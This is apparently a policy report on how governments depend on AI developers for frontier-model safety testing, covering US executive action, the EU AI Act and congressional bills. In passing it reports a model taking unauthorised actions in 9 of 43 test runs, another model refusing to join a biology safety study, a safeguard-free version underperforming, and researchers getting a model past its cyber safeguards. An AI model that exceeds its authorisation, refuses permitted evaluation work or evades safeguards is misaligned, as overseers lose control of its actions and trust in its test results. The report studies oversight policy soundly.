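A government depends on a developer when it needs something that the developer can withhold and that is hard to get elsewhere. The six most important things are access to models, technical information about them, data on how people use them, skilled staff, permission to publish, and action on the findings. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how the work has gone so far.

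| Input | Classified evaluations | Threat intelligence | Comparisons across developers | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | High: secret questions are useless without a model to answer them | Low: agencies mostly watch people | High for closed models, since every company has to agree; none for open-weight ones | Low: most measures work whatever model an attacker uses |
| Technical information | Medium: it helps explain a low score | Low: attackers' methods matter more than a model's design | High: testers must know which protections are on and how to set up each model | Low: a rough forecast of abilities is enough |
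| Usage data | Low: testers write their own prompts | High: developers hold the prompts and account records | Low: the tests produce their own data | Medium: public sources show which AI tools exist, but rarely how organisations use them |
| Skilled staff | Medium: government has weapons scientists but few experts in elicitation | Medium: agencies have analysts but need some AI specialists | High: most of the work is elicitation and software | Low: the work mainly needs doctors, engineers and emergency planners |
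| Permission to publish | Low: official secrecy usually prevents publication anyway | Medium: companies may object to details about their users | High: a bad result may cost the tester access to the next model | Low: most of the evidence comes from public bodies |
| Action on findings | High: only the developer can change a closed model | Medium: developers can ban accounts, but police can make arrests | High: only the developer can fix a weakness in a closed model | Medium: developers help find software flaws, but others repair them |

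Government institutes need the most from developers when they compare closed models, even though this is one of the better uses of their time, and the least when they work on resilience.

Governments can easily overlook that they need technical information from developers to interpret a test result. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that Anthropic's nuclear classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That goes too far, because a model might piece together something secret from public facts, but Khlaaf is right that the training data matters. If Claude did badly on the NNSA's questions because its training left the subject out, someone with the missing documents might get much better answers from it.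 *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists training data, size and architecture among the things Anthropic has not disclosed about its Mythos 5 model.

Even when governments can test a model with reduced safeguards, they need the developer to explain how it behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with the model, that a version without safeguards still occasionally refused harmful biology tasks or underperformed on them. A government tester who didn't know this could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

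Some problems don't show up in tests of the model. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where it collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A government that tested only the public service would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

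Developers can't stop their researchers from joining a government, but they can offer them more money to stay. CEPA reports that UK AISI's recruits from Google DeepMind and other companies helped it win the companies' trust. But people also leave government for industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco.

The evidence on publication is more encouraging, at least in Britain. AISI (2026) published its investigation of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI can evidently publish findings that embarrass a developer, but this incident also embarrassed the institute, so neither side could easily have kept quiet about it.

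In the United States, the government may be a bigger obstacle to publication than developers are, and a developer's permission to publish does little good if officials don't want to. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over how little federal agencies have revealed about their testing of frontier models.

### Needing the model instead of the developer's word

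A government that doesn't test AI models for nuclear risks has to trust developers' accounts of what information their models can provide about nuclear weapons. With classified testing, the government's own scientists can judge the answers for themselves. But the government still needs the developer to put each new model on a secure system, since a result for one model may not apply to the next.

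Relying on developers to supply models is still better than relying on assurances that the models are safe. A mistaken assurance could go unnoticed for years, whereas officials would know at once if a developer refused to supply a model, and could warn other agencies or put pressure on the company.

Classified testing can also make a government dependent on other companies. In June 2026, NNSA and Amazon Web Services launched a cloud system for secret nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). If the agency tests models there, it will need Amazon as well as the developer. The weapons laboratories have their own supercomputers, so Amazon would probably be easier to replace than the model.

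The government can test open-weight models and public products without permission, but it still needs someone to act on what it finds. Only the companies that offer the four chatbots in the GAO's undercover test can make them harder to trick. With an open-weight model, the government has to turn to whoever can reduce the harm outside the model, such as a software company that can fix a flaw or a DNA supplier that can refuse an order.

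Some of those people answer to the government. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install a patch, for example, and police can arrest a criminal who uses an open-weight model. Testing open-weight models therefore reduces dependence on developers, provided that the government has a plan for using the results without the developers' involvement.

### If a developer stopped cooperating tomorrow

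One way to measure dependence is to suppose that a leading developer stops answering the government's calls tomorrow, and ask what work would stop.

The NNSA could not test the company's next model. The agency would keep its list of warning signs, and the company could still run a classifier built from that list on its servers. But the agency could no longer check the classifier's labels or help update it as models and users changed. The classifier might begin to fail long before anyone noticed.

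Comparisons would suffer sooner because they need several companies to agree. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of refusing access to its next model, an institute that wanted to compare three models would get all of them about 73% of the time (0.9³), and one that wanted five would get them all about 59% of the time. In practice, several companies may refuse at once because one government can put pressure on them all. The missing model might also be the most dangerous, since a company or its government would have the most reason to protect it.

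If a developer released a model to the public, government testers could buy an account, but they would have to deal with the model's filters and refusals. They could also wait several months for an open-weight model with similar abilities. Officials would then learn roughly what the original model could do, but too late to prepare for its release.

If a developer stopped cooperating on threat intelligence, police would lose its voluntary tips and might need a court order to get its records. They would still have intercepts, informants and victims' reports. The developer would probably keep banning criminals, since misuse also harms its business, but investigators might never hear about the accounts it closed.

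Most resilience work would continue. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse might lose a model it uses to look for software flaws, but health officials could still test sewage, and emergency planners could still hold exercises.

### The break with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic came close to such a break, though it was the government that ended the cooperation. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic rejected the terms on 26 February.

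The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's complaint that a vendor was trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Former defence and intelligence officials objected that the law was meant to protect the country from foreign adversaries.

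The president's order put nuclear safety testing in doubt, even though the dispute was not about that testing. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That seems to include the classifier project.

There seems to be no public account of how the review ended or whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September summarise its findings on chemical, biological and autonomy risks, but not nuclear ones. The omission is weak evidence that the testing stopped, because Anthropic had adopted a new safety policy with different priorities in February, and secret work might have continued without being disclosed.

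Other agencies kept working with Anthropic or soon resumed. By May the US testing centre, CAISI, had renegotiated its agreement with the company. In June an official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government systems (Finley, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The model found some within hours, though the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. In August the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about new voluntary cyber tests, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

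Some cooperation therefore continued despite the order to stop using the company's products, presumably because agencies wanted what its strongest model could do. The case shows that a dispute over a military contract can threaten unrelated safety tests, but not how the government would cope if a developer permanently refused to cooperate.

The dispute also showed that a government can switch models more easily when it is buying them than when it is testing them. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified military systems in Claude's place. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier. But a safety tester can't replace Claude with ChatGPT, because a test of one reveals little about what a would-be bomb maker could learn from the other. Claude also remained on sale to the public,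 so if the NNSA did stop testing it, the government lost information about a risk without reducing that risk. An exemption for safety testing would have avoided this with little disadvantage to the Pentagon.

The legal dispute continues. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continuing to use Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

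On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself restart nuclear testing, because the designation concerns the Pentagon's systems and contractors, and the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department.

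### Late, partial and refused access

Critics warned early on that voluntary testing would leave developers in control. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. It found that companies could decide which tests to allow, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Interviewees also said that test results did not always change what companies did or whether they released a model.

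Since then, some results have clearly changed what companies did. CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone before the model's release. According to CEPA, the Ada Lovelace Institute has more recently called UK AISI's work "world-leading". But doing good work does not give an institute the right to test companies' models.

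The record on access is worse. Testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in UK AISI's study of biological tools. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic did give American organisations access before release (cited in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

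The refusal was especially damaging because UK AISI couldn't buy an account instead. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Five months earlier, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the safety of Mythos Preview, and it published a warning about that model's hacking ability within a week.

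Anthropic's reasons are not clear from the public reports. UK AISI had disclosed its testing incident four weeks before the release, and a developer could reasonably want proof that the institute had fixed its security. But later in September, Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit another model and that OpenAI might do the same. If the main explanation is the White House's reported request that American authorities test new models first, better security at UK AISI would not have helped, because the institute needed a foreign government's permission as well as the developer's.

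These cases support the critics' concerns about access more than their doubts about the value of testing. When UK AISI gets a model early enough, developers fix at least some of the problems it finds. But voluntary access is least reliable for unusually powerful models, which officials most need to examine.

### What developers want from governments

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reply that developers also depend on governments. A developer needs officials to grant security clearances and the NNSA to tell it which nuclear conversations are dangerous. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues that combining the two sides' strengths makes models more trustworthy for users. A developer's own safety team can't supply a favourable view from a weapons agency.

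Government work can also lead to more business. In *Genesis Mission partnership*, Anthropic lists the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department and says it hopes to expand the relationship. It suggests that Claude could help scientists use fifty years of the department's research. Anthropic therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to keep the NNSA's cooperation.

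Developers also benefit from working with UK AISI. If it finds serious weaknesses before a release, the developer gets free expert work and avoids having criminals find them first. Developers would lose this if they shut the institute out, which probably explains much of their cooperation so far.

The reply is correct, but a developer's threat to withhold cooperation is more credible than the government's. If the NNSA refused to help a developer recognise dangerous nuclear conversations, the public would bear much of the risk, so the agency would find that threat hard to carry out. A developer that refuses to hand over a model loses some free advice and goodwill, but it can still release the model.

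The 2026 dispute also suggests that a leading developer can survive a public break with its government. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after Trump's order. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the company could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, though a supply chain designation could damage its partnerships with other businesses. The government's strongest threats came from its powers over contractors and exports, which have little to do with its skill at testing AI.

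A smaller developer would be in a weaker position, because it might need a government's endorsement to win customers. Mutual dependence may therefore work best with companies not yet at the frontier.

### Governments with no leading developer at home

Most governments have less to bargain with than the United States or Britain. Germany's National Security Council agreed on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute. LawAI (2026), an AI law research institute, describes it as a virtual body that starts with staff from two existing agencies, one for information security and one for telecommunications and other networks. A government spokesperson said this initial team was already operating by early August and exchanging technical information with partners in Britain, France and the EU.

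Proposals for the German institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to UK AISI's £66 million. Ordinary German public-sector pay would make it hard to use that money well, because pay for AI safety specialists in industry has risen 45% since 2023. LawAI suggests setting the institute up as a government-owned company, which could pay more if Parliament exempted it from the usual limits.

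Both agencies behind the institute can also enforce regulations. A developer might hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model if the networks agency could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act. LawAI therefore recommends keeping developers' confidential information from the regulators and giving them only general findings about AI risks.

That would probably improve the institute's access to models but make its findings harder to act on. If German testers found a serious weakness in one company's model, they might have to ask the company to fix it while keeping the details from officials who could pressure it to do so. UK AISI faces less of this conflict because it has no in-house regulators and does not try to impose requirements.

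LawAI warns that without its own testing capacity, Germany will depend on what institutes abroad are willing to share. Building that capacity will help German officials interpret foreign results and spot poor tests, but it won't give them access to closed American models. Britain reportedly lost early access to two developers' models even though it has an experienced institute, close intelligence ties with Washington and Google DeepMind's headquarters, so goodwill alone is unlikely to get Germany better treatment.

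Countries in this position can still learn from what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, and does not evaluate the models. Such a study can identify missing evidence and help officials ask better questions, but a well-written system card may still describe a dangerous model.

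Germany would do better to start with work that doesn't require an American company's consent. It can test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and examine how public chatbots behave in German, which foreign testers may neglect. Its police and intelligence agencies can study how criminals and hostile states use AI against German targets. It can also prepare its hospitals and power grids, which no foreign institute will do for it.

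## Whether governments can get access without relying on goodwill

A government that doesn't want its safety testing to depend on a developer's goodwill can keep cooperation voluntary but put pressure on developers that refuse, require cooperation by law, or build up its own staff and computers so that it needs less help. The United States has relied mostly on pressure since June 2026, while the European Union has a law.

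None of the three secures everything that a developer can withhold. The entries in this table are judgements:

| Input | Voluntary scheme backed by pressure | Legal powers | Public capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Usually, while the threat is credible | Yes, for models the law covers | Open-weight models and public products only |
| Technical information | Some, depending on what the developer agrees to | Yes, if the law asks for it | Partly, because skilled testers can work some of it out |
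| Usage data | Reports of misuse, if the developer agrees | Yes, within the limits of privacy law | No |
| Skilled staff | No | No | Yes |
| Permission to publish | Rarely, because secrecy is often part of the deal | Yes, if the law provides for it | Only for tests that need no developer's help |
| Action on findings | Often, through the same pressure | Yes, through orders and fines | No, apart from warnings and protections outside the model |

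### What the June order set up

The American arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Besides creating the clearinghouse for software flaws, the order sets out how the government can examine a model before release. Section 3 of the order describes the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
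2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 May and to the public in June. The government could start testing on 1 April, a month before the companies get the model and about two months before the public does.

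The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would fall outside the definition. The order also does not specify what "access" means, so a developer could offer anything from a chat window to a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Testers often lack information about models' design, training data and red-teaming results, and the Service expects companies that join to face more probing questions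 about all three.

### Two releases in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a compulsory power, to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cyber tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

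Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cyber security leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

By 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 was available worldwide again. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic has to hand over.

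On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it openly as planned. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

A company might agree to wait because it fears a forced shutdown. Suppose a short delay would cost it $50 million and a shutdown would cost $300 million. Waiting is then cheaper if the company thinks the chance of a shutdown is above one in six. After 12 June, OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was higher than that. A company would have less reason to wait if it had seen no shutdowns for two years, or if it believed the White House needed its products too much to act.

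### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The benchmark and threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

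Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August reviewed the framework and agreed to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its main terms, citing people briefed on its contents. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies carry out a 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.

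The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is probably its most serious gap. An American company would not have to go through a review before publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can recall them afterwards. Changing this would be difficult even with a new law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

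Officials also encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release. Test results are more relevant when the model is close to what customers will get. But if testers find a serious fault a month before launch, the developer has little time to retrain the model, and may already have been using it internally for months.

The NSA wants to see more than the framework covers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters a great deal to Britain, whose institute had lost early access to some models the month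 before.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several" models, but the report does not name them or give the reasons.

### Voluntary scheme or licence?

The scheme is formally voluntary. The order creates no duty to submit a model, and the framework does not affect most of the industry. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets the clause on licensing as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the government benchmark could still become the basis for a mandatory system later.

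Critics from different political camps think the licensing system already exists. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

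The June events contradict the spirit of the order but probably not its text, although the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of the order. The clause says only that section 3 does not authorise licensing. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on one of those powers. The clause therefore does not guarantee developers that the government will not block their models.

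The critics are right about how the system has worked for the leading closed developers. If the government can withdraw one company's model and a rival then waits for approval, the rival needs permission in the ordinary sense. But a normal licensing system also has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Developers have most of the burdens of a licence without its protections, and the public can't see what standard the government applies.

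### Secrecy, favouritism and candour

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models on the questions, and hackers would learn which abilities the agency feared. Neither reason justifies keeping secret the general rules on which models need review, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it. Unless those rules are public, a smaller developer can't plan for a review and a foreign government can't judge whether an American approval means anything.

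Secret discretion is also easy to use for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Those examples are hypothetical, but when the administration shut down Anthropic's models, it was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so even a sound safety decision was bound to look like retaliation.

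The Atlantic Council proposes rules that would make such decisions easier to check. The government would publish its criteria, and before shutting down a widely used model it would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days, but the written finding and a right of appeal would have let Anthropic challenge the evidence while its models were still offline.

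Pressure may also make companies less candid about weaknesses in their models. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies choose to disclose.

So far, the best evidence suggests that governments still rely on developers' goodwill for access. VandeHei reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and issued guidance on upgrading encryption.

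These conversations came after or around the June shutdown, so fear of the government evidently did not stop the leading companies from speaking. They may have spoken out of self-interest, because a company that pauses dangerous research alone falls behind its rivals, but a government can ask all of them to stop. A developer has no such incentive to report an embarrassing fault that only its own model has, and this is the kind of information companies are most likely to withhold.

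### What Europe's AI Act allows

The European Union has a much clearer legal right to information and access. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check that a general-purpose model complies with the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code.

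Under Article 93, the Commission can also act on what it finds by requiring a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses to provide information or access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using Article 92 to evaluate a model. Developers may cooperate more readily because the Commission has this power, but nobody has yet tested how quickly it would get access to a model or how well it would evaluate one.

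Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the Act's public criteria for deciding which models need the closest attention. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which a developer can calculate in advance. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, while the NSA's benchmark at least measures something an attacker would use.

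A legal right to inspect models on sale in Europe may not cover the ones that governments worry about most. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission may have no right to examine a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. It may also have no right to examine one that a company offers only in the United States, as Anthropic agreed to do with Mythos 5.

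The Act also leaves national security to the member states, and the Commission has no weapons laboratories or intelligence agency of its own. It can legally demand access to a model for a biological test, but it would need a national government's help to base that test on secret information.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. bill closest to a licensing law is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying an advanced system if they had not complied. The text on Congress.wiki includes classified testing and a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

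The Energy Department is a sensible home for the programme where nuclear risks are concerned, because it already has the weapons laboratories. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which might not deter the richest developers, though courts could impose more. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that as its latest action by mid-2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a separate House proposal, would also require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

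The FRONTIER Act has had more attention recently, but it would not give officials a veto. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several others on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

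The bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that under the draft, private auditors would examine models after training, and CAISI would get $100 million a year to oversee the auditors. Officials would learn more about each developer, but they would still need the developer's agreement or another law to run a secret test on an unreleased model.

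In late August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 2 December, there were still no new federal laws of this kind. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

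Some developers now say they want legislation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block training or releases. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb costs that start-ups can't. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by varying its duties with company size, but a small company with a dangerous model might then face lighter checks.

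A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This standard would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but officials might have to wait until a danger was imminent. The evidence made public about Fable 5 would probably not have met it. Setting a lower bar for requiring a test than for blocking a release would address much of this problem, because a test harms a developer far less if suspicions about its model are wrong.

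### Paying for public capacity

Laws and pressure can get government testers access to a model, but the testers also need the expertise to evaluate it. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, estimates that a larger version of the American testing centre CAISI, which it calls CAISI+, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The total over the first five years would be between $490 million and $1.05 billion. Even the lowest set-up estimate is about five times the total funding that the America First Policy Institute counted for CAISI.

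If half the annual budget went to staff, at an average of $350,000 each including benefits and overheads, the low figure would pay for about 95 people and the high one for about 220. That range is close to Stein and colleagues' lowest estimate of 100 to 200 people, and several times CAISI's staff. The other half could pay for secure computers and for running the models in long tests.

The proposal's cost looks reasonable. Its high annual figure is well above the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft, but its low figure is below that amount, so Congress could fund a serious version of the centre without agreeing to the whole plan. Hiring would be harder, because a bigger budget doesn't raise the limit on federal pay.

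More capacity would make CAISI much better at testing open-weight models and interpreting what developers tell it, but would not give it access to unreleased closed models. The government could in theory train its own frontier model, but testing that model would reveal little about what Claude or ChatGPT could do.

The NSA's experience also shows that skilled staff can't test a model without access to it. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. That seems too strong given CAISI's published work, but the NSA is certainly far larger, with tens of thousands of skilled people at its headquarters. Yet DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June, during the government's own dispute with Anthropic.

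Which agency gets the money also matters. The Atlantic Council would make CAISI the lead evaluator because a standards body working under public agreements is more open than an intelligence agency. It would let the Commerce Department restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The NSA is better suited to testing for code-breaking and network attacks, but it has no special knowledge of biological viruses, and its results would usually stay secret. A larger CAISI could run the broad tests and publish most of the results, while the NSA handled the classified cyber work.

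Legal access can make a shortage of staff worse. Suppose a thorough test takes ten people three weeks, or 30 person-weeks. A centre with 25 testers has about 107 person-weeks in a 30-day review period, enough for three models if everyone does nothing else. If the centre had to review six models in that period under a new law, the testers would have to skip some or test them all less thoroughly. They could save time by asking the developers for their internal results, but they would then be relying on the companies' word again.
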